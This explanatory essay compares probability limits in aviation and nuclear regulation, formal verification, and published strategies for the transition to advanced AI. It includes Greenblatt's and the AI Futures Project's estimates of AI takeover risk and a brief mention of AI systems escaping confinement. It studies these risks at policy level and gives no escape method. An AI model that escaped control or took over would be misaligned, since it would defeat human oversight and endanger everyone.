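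A register of companies' promises would make broken ones easier to see, but a company could still choose a trigger it never expects to reach, or deny that it has reached one. Someone outside the company would have to set the trigger and judge the evidence, and the same rule would have to apply to its competitors. In AI, those competitors include companies in other countries, where a national regulator has no authority.

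## Probability limits and safety guarantees in regulation

Public authorities already set safety limits for aircraft, nuclear power stations and other technologies that can kill many people at once. They usually permit an activity if its chance of disaster is below some limit, then weigh costs and benefits to decide whether to require more safety. They seldom require the safest possible design.

### A limit instead of a maximum

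Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, gave this kind of rule a mathematical form. Let *d* be the score below which an outcome counts as a disaster, and α the highest acceptable chance of one. The rule is to

choose the strategy with the highest average score, among those for which *P*(*X* < *d*) ≤ α.

The condition after the comma is called a chance constraint. In the running example, suppose any score below 20 counts as a disaster, and the probabilities are again 50% for E, 30% for M and 20% for R. The chance of disaster is then 30% for *Go now*, 20% for *Prepare first* and zero for *Stop*.

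| Highest acceptable chance of disaster | Strategies allowed | Choice |
|---:|---|---|
| 35% | All three | Go now |
| 25% | Prepare first, Stop | Prepare first |
| 10% | Stop | Stop |

Maximising the probability of success would select *Prepare first* every time. With a loose limit, the society instead accepts a higher chance of disaster to gain one point of average score. With a strict limit, it chooses a strategy that never reaches the success threshold of 50. (*Pilot*, the strategy with a trial year, has a 6% chance of disaster and the highest average, so it would win under all three limits if it were available.)

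The same difference appears in investment. Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, found conditions under which a planner can replace a chance constraint with one that contains nothing random. For example, if returns follow a bell curve, keeping the chance of a loss below 5% means keeping the mean at least 1.64 standard deviations above zero. Both portfolios in the earlier "safety first" example pass this test, so the investor would take the one with the 10% mean return, whereas Roy's rule selects the steadier one with the 6% mean.

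A limit also implies a judgment about how bad a disaster is. A society that maximised its average score would prefer *Stop* to *Prepare first* only if it subtracted at least 175 extra points for each disaster, on a scale from 0 to 100. Anyone who sets the limit at 10% is in effect accepting that penalty, probably without having calculated it. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* compares chance constraints with a method that puts an explicit cost on recovering from a failure, and concludes that chance constraints are "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". That seems too harsh when people can agree on a limit but not on how bad a disaster would be.

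Limits also usually apply only to the risk an activity adds. If the background risk were 0.2% a year, a limit of 0.1% on total risk would rule out every option, including doing nothing.

### Aircraft

American law sets the safety standard for airliners in words. Under the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024), any failure that could be catastrophic must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single fault. The FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines an extremely improbable failure as one that nobody expects to happen during the working life of all aircraft of a given type.

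The limit of one in a billion per hour of flight appears in a 1988 guidance circular cited by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* covers how to calculate the average. The limit is based on the accident record. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system faults caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per ten million hours and divided that rate among an assumed hundred possible catastrophic failures.

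If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours. A failure whose probability is exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of happening at least once in that time, which fits the legal wording fairly well.

A strict limit is useful only if engineers apply it to the right failures. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system reacted to false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract this failure, so it did not class the failure as catastrophic or hold the system to the one-in-a-billion standard.

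### Nuclear power

The US Congress required nuclear plants to provide "adequate protection" but never defined the term. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tried to state more precisely what level of safety was enough. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes the resulting policy, adopted in 1986. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. In the 1980s that limit was roughly one in two million a year. A similar goal covers cancer deaths within ten miles.

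These goals are hard to apply directly to a reactor, so the NRC also uses simpler figures. Severe damage to the core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years. But in 1993 the NRC's staff gave up on defining a "large release", after finding that any definition would make the release guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was meant to support.

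None of these figures is a licensing standard. In 1990 the commissioners judged the estimates too uncertain for that, and the NRC uses the goals mainly to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough. It presumes that a plant that follows the regulations is adequately safe. To demand a further improvement to an existing plant, the NRC must normally show that the improvement would make people substantially safer and that the added safety would justify the cost. The 1983 version of the goals left out sabotage because the commissioners saw no basis for measuring its probability.

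Britain uses two limits on the yearly risk of death. For a member of the public, a risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable. The upper limit for workers is 1 in 1,000, according to the safety consultancy Risktec, and was originally close to the risk in the most dangerous jobs. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) first published this approach in 1988, in response to a recommendation by Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into a new nuclear power station. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended it to other industries.

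Between the two limits, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a phrase that matters more in law than the numerical limits. HSE traces its meaning to a mining case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, in which the Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the measures needed to remove it. A company can refuse a safety measure only if the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The middle band corrects one fault of a single limit, which gives a company no reason to improve once it has passed.

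### How the limit changes with the size of the disaster

A limit on each person's risk doesn't distinguish many small accidents from one enormous one. If everyone on Earth faced a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death, the result could be about 8,000 separate deaths a year or a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction. The HSE would call each person's risk broadly acceptable in both cases.

Many regulators therefore set separate limits for accidents that kill large numbers of people. Koessler and colleagues report that the Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people. The limit falls with the square of the number of deaths, to 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000. They also cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million, for transporting dangerous substances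 in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

No regulator designed these curves for human extinction. Extending the Dutch curve to eight billion deaths would give a limit of about 10⁻²³ a year, and no one could show that any human activity meets it. An extinction limit would need its own justification, including a view about how much future generations matter.

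### Nuclear predictions and the accident record

Commercial reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and had three major accidents with severe core damage: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. If every reactor had exactly met the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the expected number would be two. Three or more would happen by chance about a third of the time, so the count alone is not good evidence that reactors have missed the benchmark.

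The record looks worse if we count reactors, because three melted down at Fukushima, making five in all. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 and failures were independent, five would happen only about 5% of the time, but the three at Fukushima shared a cause. A tsunami about 14 metres high overwhelmed defences built for about 6 metres and knocked out power and cooling across the site. The mistake was partly to underestimate the wave and partly to treat backup systems as if they would fail separately.

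More optimistic estimates are harder to reconcile with the record. In 1975 an American study put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The Three Mile Island accident happened four years later, when American plants had accumulated about 500 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the chance of a core melting by then was about 2.5%. Japanese utilities now estimate rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per reactor-year for their operating reactors. At 1 in 100,000, the chance of three or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be about 1 in 900.

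That shows such low rates did not hold for the industry as a whole. The Japanese figures could still be right, because operators have improved their plants after each accident and Chernobyl had an unusually dangerous design, but testing the new figures will take a very long time.

### Why testing can't show that a risk is tiny

Suppose a system goes through *n* independent trials without a failure. If its chance of failing in each trial is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A statistician can rule out, at the 95% confidence level, any *p* that makes this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives an upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n* when *n* is large.

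| Limit to be shown | Testing needed, without a single failure |
|---|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 per trial | 3,000 trials |
| 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | 30,000 reactor-years |
| 1 in a billion per flight hour | 3 billion hours |

To complete the testing in the last row, 1,000 aircraft would have to fly day and night for more than 340 years. All the world's reactors together would take over 70 years to accumulate the 30,000 reactor-years.

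The trials must also resemble real use. A million tests in calm weather reveal little about storms, and repeating a test under the same conditions may add almost nothing. Trials cannot guide the decision to make a transition that happens only once, because a single success rules out only failure rates above 95% and the result comes after the decision.

Regulators fill the gap with evidence about how the system works. Engineers test components separately and combine the results. Suppose an aircraft has two control channels, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. About 300,000 hours of testing without a failure could support that rate for each channel. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, a tenth of the limit. But if just 1% of failures affect both channels at once, the chance rises to about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the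 limit.

Because shared causes are easy to miss, regulators don't rely on this multiplication alone. The FAA bans designs in which a single fault would be catastrophic, however unlikely that fault is. Two channels running the same software would produce the same error, so aviation standards specify how thoroughly developers must review and test critical software instead of requiring them to prove a failure rate.

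Nuclear regulators rely on several layers of protection, an approach they call "defence in depth". Designers try to prevent core damage, but they also surround the reactor with a containment building. The NRC's advisers wanted that building to fail in no more than one in ten core-damage accidents. Regulators also approve plants more readily far from cities and require emergency plans. At Three Mile Island about half the core melted, but the containment held and little radiation escaped.

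Regulators also learn from incidents and near misses, and can order changes. They grounded the 737 MAX for well over a year while Boeing corrected it. This works for fleets of aircraft, but it offers no protection against a first failure that leaves nobody alive to learn from it.

### Limits for advanced AI

Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold for frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose systems). A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used in training. Compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, so they would use it to decide which models need a closer look. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon. A risk threshold directly limits the probability of a given amount of harm.

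Risk thresholds are arguably best in principle, because they limit harm, which is what society cares about. A company that sets a numerical limit in advance will find it harder to decide later that whatever risk it has created is acceptable. Measuring risk in a common unit also lets regulators treat different dangers consistently, whereas separate capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons might allow very different amounts of harm.

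The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. A strict limit also encourages low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of a possible attack to a different assessor, so that nobody can easily adjust the total risk estimate. For now, they recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which companies would then use for most decisions.

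Suppose, for example, that 100 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. Together they have about a 1 in 1,000 chance. If the limit on added risk is another 1 in 1,000, the capability threshold should be set where a model would double each group's chance. But if there are actually 1,000 such groups, the same threshold allows ten times as much added risk. The recommendation makes day-to-day decisions easier, but whoever chooses the threshold still has to make an uncertain estimate of the risk.

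The limit also needs a clear scope. In 2016, American regulators replaced three separate limits for rocket launches, each of 30 in a million, with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which hardly changed the total. But if a company could divide one danger into ten categories, each with the original limit, it could create ten times the risk without exceeding any of the limits.

Competition makes the scope harder to decide. If a company counts only the risk its model adds beyond that of systems its competitors already offer or will soon release, it may report almost none. Every company could do this while the total risk kept rising. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to.

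Recent AI rules mostly avoid setting a maximum probability of harm. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Under the accompanying voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, developers define measurable tiers of risk and explain which they consider acceptable. They choose the levels themselves, and the tiers must refer to capabilities, but risk estimates are optional. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess the risk of catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but it sets no maximum probability for them. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also rely mainly on capabilities.

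A numerical limit borrowed from another industry would be very demanding. AI researchers' median estimate of a 5% chance of human extinction or permanent loss of power, spread evenly over a century, is about 1 in 2,000 a year. That is five times the level British regulators consider unacceptable for a member of the public, even before allowing for everyone dying together. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, but even if it were ten times too high, the risk would still be in the band where British companies have to keep reducing it.

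When reliable numbers are not available, a regulator can ask for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear regulators have long required them, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) examines how they should work for frontier AI. A safety case can include probabilities, but it also exposes the reasoning behind them to criticism.

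### What a formal guarantee covers

A more ambitious proposal would replace estimates with proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems used in critical settings should meet standards at least as strict as those for other critical infrastructure. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety.

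The approach has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. If the world model includes uncertainty, the guarantee may be an upper bound on the probability of harm.

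Such a proof could achieve what testing cannot, as recent work on ordinary software shows. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs that Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs cover 239 small test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Developers normally run these programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to look for crashes. Claude proved that the programs would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. Testing could not cover all of these inputs, because the number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits.

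The new project was also fast. Experts needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating-system kernel, while the new project took a few weeks, though Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts its length at a billion lines in the proof language Rocq. Nobody has to read all of them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that a small checking program, itself verified, will reject any invalid proof, even if an AI model writes nonsense.

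But a valid proof covers only the property it states. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The property in Anthropic's project was the absence of certain failures, so a library could have it and still give wrong answers. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs have become easier to produce, the difficulty has moved to choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but Keles, who is very optimistic about the technology, also warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

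The proof also holds only for the modelled system. In EconoTimes' account, each program runs alone on a modelled RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of the Linux operating system. Most phones and personal computers use other kinds of processor, and even a real RISC-V processor may behave in ways the model leaves out. The seL4 proofs, for example, did not cover how long operations take. They therefore remained valid but did not rule out the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which researchers revealed in 2018 and which use tiny differences in timing to steal data from processors.

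Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone could build a good enough model of the world. Chip designers work with components built to follow exact rules, and they still find full verification difficult. In one project published in 2023, engineers had to split the problem into parts before a computer could prove that a circuit divided numbers correctly, and the proof then took 7.5 hours to run. Designers still rely on simulation to check whole chips. Proving that an AI system will never help design a harmful drug would require a model of human biology that nobody has, and proving that it will never manipulate voters would require a model of politics.

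This objection is strong against guarantees for a general-purpose system acting freely in the world, but weaker for narrow tasks, such as controlling a power grid, where engineers already have fairly good models. Proofs that software is free of certain flaws could also make it harder for an AI system to escape from the computers that confine it, and they don't require a model of the whole world.

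A proof removes the risk of disaster only if both the model and the specification are right. By the formula for flawed arguments, if there were a 1% chance that either is wrong and a 10% chance of disaster in that case, the remaining risk would be 1 in 1,000, which may be a great improvement but is far from zero.

In the running example, a proof would be most useful in state M, where the technology is safe only after long preparation. If AI made the work quick enough to finish before the rival acted, *Prepare first* could also succeed in R. But the proof would cover only the society's own system, and the rival might still launch an unverified one.

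## Comparing strategies for the transition to advanced AI

The published strategies for advanced AI range from stopping its development by treaty to building it as fast as possible. Each depends on something its supporters can't guarantee, such as a rival government keeping its word or a company's lead lasting long enough. A strategy's value also depends on how likely anyone is to adopt it.

### Stopping by treaty

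*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, describes four ways the world might handle AI. In "Light-Touch", governments leave AI companies mostly free, much as they do now. In "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control development elsewhere. In "Threat of Sabotage", rival states hold back each other's AI projects by attacking them or threatening to. In "Off Switch and Halt", which Barnett and Scher prefer, countries build the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous AI work everywhere, and then use them. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

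If governments build the switch before deciding whether to use it, they don't have to agree yet on how dangerous AI is, only that they might one day want to stop.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have drafted an agreement for the halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI systems that are safe. Much of the draft concerns verification, because the parties would not trust each other.

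The ban on research is probably the hardest part to enforce. Inspectors can find a data centre, but a better training method may be known to only a few people. Each improvement lets a smaller data centre produce a dangerous system, so a halt that covered only large training runs would become weaker every year.

### Slowing down until 2040

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, recommends a deal that lets development continue slowly. Its Plan A is written as a year-by-year story in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) summarises the story in detail.

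In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to declare their AI chips, admit each other's inspectors and pause all new training. Existing models keep running. Development resumes in 2030 under four principles: take as much time as safety needs, publish nearly all AI research, let many companies and countries catch up, and keep progress reversible. Development stops again in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field. Those systems then spend several years working on alignment under close guard, and the careful move towards superintelligence begins in 2040.

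Reversibility matters because the world will have many more chips by the time a deal breaks down, so a new race would be faster than the one the deal stopped. In the story, China therefore builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, where the other side could easily seize them. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy its own chips to stop the other from taking them.

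The plan needs inspectors to find almost all the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, estimates that they could trace 98.5% of them. A government that hid the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, describes verification as fairly cheap in an interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The first equipment would cost less than ten billion dollars, and it might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

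The deal must also last. Alexander points out that the START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades but expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 28% chance of lasting twenty-five.

The AI Futures Project prefers a slowdown (Plan A) to a halt (Plan S), mainly because it expects even a well-run halt to collapse within a decade or so. By then, safety researchers would have learned less than under Plan A because they would have had only old systems to study. The project acknowledges that Plan S might still be better, and that it is simpler and so harder for regulators to get wrong. Someone who thinks alignment will take fifty years, or that a treaty could last that long, should prefer the halt.

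Critics also object to publishing the research. A LessWrong commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* argued that open publication would help someone discover a method for building superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted to make spreading such ideas a crime. Another reader asked what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such a method, since each could then use it in secret. As a compromise, one contributor to the project suggested restricting the supply of chips while letting research continue, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years.

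### Keeping a lead

If no deal is possible, a careful developer might still have time for safety work by staying well ahead of its rivals. In the AI Futures Project's Plan B, the American president merges the work of the leading companies into one project, sabotages China's, and uses the extra time for safety. The plan works only if the sabotage succeeds without starting a war and the government slows down once it is ahead. The AI Futures Project worries that a president might keep the sabotage and drop the slowdown, which would be worse than an ordinary race. China would also have strong reason to retaliate, as Hendrycks and colleagues warn about any bid for sole dominance.

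Plan C relies on the leading company using part of its lead to work on safety. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* sets out a strategy for such a company, which it calls Magma. Before AI greatly speeds up its research, Magma should raise awareness of the dangers, prepare to use its AI systems for safety research, and build extreme security. After that, it should aim to safely automate further development, help bring about a long coordinated pause, or destroy itself. The strategy requires that Magma's lead lasts and that its managers are willing to give up that lead.

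In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) question whether the lead matters so much. They consider it dangerous to race in the belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people) will dominate the others for good. They recommend that the United States prepare to ride out the transition whoever is ahead, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Drawing on measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, they would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and build defences against AI-enabled attacks.

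Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that AI systems will probably cause frequent accidents, and that a country's real gain is what remains after paying for them. Suppose the first country to adopt advanced AI gains 100 units a year and loses 40 to accidents. A second country starts two years later with the same gains but loses only 20. Its total net gain matches the first country's eight years after the first one started, and is larger from then on.

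This kind of resilience is valuable in almost any future that people survive, but Jackson is mainly concerned with accidents much smaller than a national catastrophe. Relying on resilience to get through the transition is a sound plan if the worst outcome is a war or an economic crisis, but resilience gives little protection against an AI system that can defeat every country at once.

### How a race uses up a lead

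*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how much safety a lead allows when teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

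A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*) from letting it win. The follower could instead overtake by cutting its own safety level to just below *s* − Δ, for an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. Overtaking pays when

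*s* > Δ / *e*,

so the leader stays ahead only by keeping its safety level at or below Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is therefore 70%. If enmity were 0.5, it would be 40%, and if enmity were 0.3 or less, the leader could take every precaution.

The results also depend on the number of teams and on what they know. These are the average chances of disaster when enmity is 1:

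| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% |

A higher μ means that skill matters more and skimping on safety matters less, which makes the race safer. More teams make it more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that more information also increases the danger, because teams that know they are close have to cut their precautions sharply to stay in front.

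Plan A would publish nearly everything, which looks bad in the model because nobody there can stop a team from skimping on precautions. Under Plan A, inspectors and competitors could see a company cutting its precautions, and governments could make it stop. Openness is probably dangerous while a race continues and useful once there is a way to enforce limits, so it matters a great deal whether governments introduce openness or enforcement first.

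The model is deliberately simple. Each team chooses its precautions once, so it can't respond to what the others do or make a deal with them. The winner takes everything, an assumption that Frelinger and Mueller reject. In the model, a team that takes every precaution runs no risk, but alignment may be so difficult that even a very careful winner would be in danger. The result about enmity seems likely to hold without these assumptions, since countries would have less reason to take risks to avoid losing if they could trust the winner to share the benefits.

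### The case for carrying on

People can oppose a slowdown and still accept that AI is dangerous. Alexander, who supports Plan A, states part of their case well: holding back technology has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make. Limited restrictions cause avoidable poverty and death, and extensive ones may end progress altogether. Everyone who wants to block a technology thinks their case is the exception, so a rule against blocking technology except when justified would prevent almost no restrictions.

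During a delay, the background risk also continues, as do the ordinary deaths that Bostrom counts in his paper on timing. Restrictions have drawbacks that are easy to overlook. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions rules that only rich companies can afford to follow, limits on open-source models that concentrate power in a few laboratories, and obstacles to using AI for defence. Restrictions may also keep researchers from attempting some inventions, and nobody can count those losses. The policy commentator Séb Krier, responding to Plan A, said that governments may gain dangerous new powers in the name of transparency.

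A slowdown could raise the risk from AI if it collapsed and left more chips for the race that followed. Suppose the risk at full speed is 5%. A ten-year slowdown would halve this to 2.5% if it lasted, but it has a 10% chance of collapsing, which would double the risk to 10%. The average risk from AI is then 3.25%. Adding ten years of background risk at 0.2% a year brings the total to about 5.2%, so continuing at full speed would be slightly safer.

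That argument is respectable and doesn't assume the danger is imaginary, but it depends on the starting figure. If the risk at full speed were 50%, the same slowdown would cut the total to about 34%, even though disaster would be certain if the slowdown collapsed. Semafor reports that some opponents of Plan A dismiss the idea that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity. Refuting that isn't enough to defeat the case for a slowdown, because a risk far short of inevitable would still justify one that worked reasonably well.

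Supporters of Plan A also deny that it would feel slow. In the story, the economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and Alexander imagines cures for cancer by 2035. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that 50% growth in a year is realistic. If he is right because AI will be much less powerful than the project expects, a slowdown would delay fewer benefits, but there would also be less reason for one.

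### Putting numbers on the plans

Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts strategies by how much political support they need. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes these plans, along with a Plan E for when hardly anyone tries:

| Plan | Who acts | Time or effort available for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
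| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | A limited share of the company's computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

Greenblatt estimates that the risk of an AI takeover would be 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are personal judgments about how much the extra time and effort would help, not figures derived from a model or a record of past cases. thezvi notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Greenblatt was the second most accurate of 413 entrants in a contest to forecast AI progress in 2025. That record is impressive, but the contest covered only questions that could be settled within a year.

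*AI 2040*, which Greenblatt also co-wrote with five others, uses similar letters for slightly different plans. Eli Lifland, another co-author, compared the plans assuming that someone attempts each from early 2029. The last column below gives the range of five authors' estimates.

| Plan in *AI 2040* | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
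| A: verified slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slowdown through domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends its lead | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Time accounts for much of the difference between the plans. In Lifland's comparison, the period between AI that automates programming and AI that could take over lasts about six years under Plan A and one year under Plan D. Safety researchers would do about a million person-years of work under A and about 200 under D. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures but confident that A is much better than B, C or D.

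Avoiding a takeover doesn't guarantee a great future. Lifland estimates that about 58% of the futures without a takeover would be great under Plan A (42 out of 72), but only 40% under Plan D. One fear is that a race would leave enormous power with a president or the head of a company. If these estimates are right, measuring success only by the chance of avoiding a takeover understates Plan A's advantage.

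Estimates of the risk of takeover differ most for the middling plans. Greenblatt puts the risk under Plan C at about 20%, while Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who led the project, put it at about 70%. For Plan D, the estimates run from 45% (Greenblatt) to 90% (Kokotajlo). For Plan A, they range only from 19% to 30%. Even the lowest of these is well above the 7% that Greenblatt gave in 2025, perhaps partly because the two versions of Plan A differ. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo puts the chance that Plan A ends in total catastrophe at about 15%, and compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

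### The best plan and the best plan to work for

Plan A has the lowest risk on everyone's figures, but it doesn't follow that everyone should work for it. The benefit of a campaign depends on how far it changes the chance of adoption:

reduction in total risk = probability moved × (risk under the old plan − risk under the new one).

Greenblatt's 2025 figures put the risk at 75% under Plan E and 7% under Plan A, so moving one percentage point of probability from E to A reduces the total risk by 0.68 percentage points. This is the largest reduction possible from moving one point. A campaign for Plan A would probably draw many of its points from Plans B, C or D, where the risk is already lower and the reduction is therefore smaller.

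The table compares moving one point from D to A with moving one from D to C. It uses Greenblatt's 2025 figure for A and the later figures for C and D.

| | Greenblatt | Lifland |
|---|---:|---:|
| Takeover risk under A | 7% | 28% |
| Takeover risk under C | 20% | 60% |
| Takeover risk under D | 45% | 75% |
| Risk removed by moving one point from D to A | 0.38 points | 0.47 points |
| Risk removed by moving one point from D to C | 0.25 points | 0.15 points |

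On Greenblatt's figures, working for C is better than working for A if the same effort would move at least about one and a half times as much probability to C as to A. On Lifland's figures, it would have to move more than three times as much. If Greenblatt now puts the risk under A at 19%, a percentage point of probability moved to A is worth only 0.26, and working for C would be better if C were even slightly easier to bring about than A.

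People can also make a plan safer without making it more likely. Greenblatt gives Plan D a 28% chance of happening, so research that cut the risk under D from 45% to 40% would reduce the total risk by 1.4 percentage points. The same five-point cut under a Plan A with a 5% chance would reduce it by only 0.25 points. To reduce total risk as much as the research on D, a campaign would have to move almost four points of probability from D to A, which might nearly double A's chance.

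This helps explain why Greenblatt thinks most effort should go to Plans C and D. They are much more likely than Plan A, they still leave a lot of risk to remove, and a fairly small number of people inside AI companies can affect how well they go. Greenblatt (2025) wrote that what to do about misalignment "depends a lot on the level of buy-in/political will" from AI companies, the US government and China. He thinks the priority under Plan E is to create that will.

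The advice depends on who receives it. An engineer at an AI company may be able to improve Plan D but have no influence over a treaty, while a senator is in the opposite position. And if everyone decided that Plan A was too unlikely to be worth pursuing, it would stay unlikely because nobody was working on it. Some people have to work on it to find out whether it really is unlikely.

Kokotajlo told Axios in *First look* that it is still worth recommending "what would actually be good" to an audience that probably won't listen. Alexander gives a better reason, taken from the economist Milton Friedman, which is that political change comes during crises, when people use whatever plans are ready. A campaign might therefore achieve nothing for years and then greatly shift the odds of adoption in a month. Estimates of adoption can also shift quickly, and on a Lawfare podcast Kokotajlo explained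 why he had already changed his own for Plan A.

A campaign can also partly succeed. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested that the United States might begin with domestic rules and extend them by treaty later. One proposal would require companies to use, for example, 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety work that outsiders can inspect. Another would bar them from using models less than nine months old to automate AI research. Without the treaty, the result would resemble Plan C+, where Lifland estimates the risk of takeover is still 20 percentage points lower than under Plan D. But alarm about AI could lead a government to choose the sabotage in Plan B instead.

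### Testing AI strategies across many futures

Analysts could in principle compare these strategies by using Robust Decision Making, which runs each plan through thousands of simulated futures. Max Reddel proposed in 2023 that AI policy researchers adopt such methods. They would build simulation models of AI development and society, and look for policies that do well on several goals at once.

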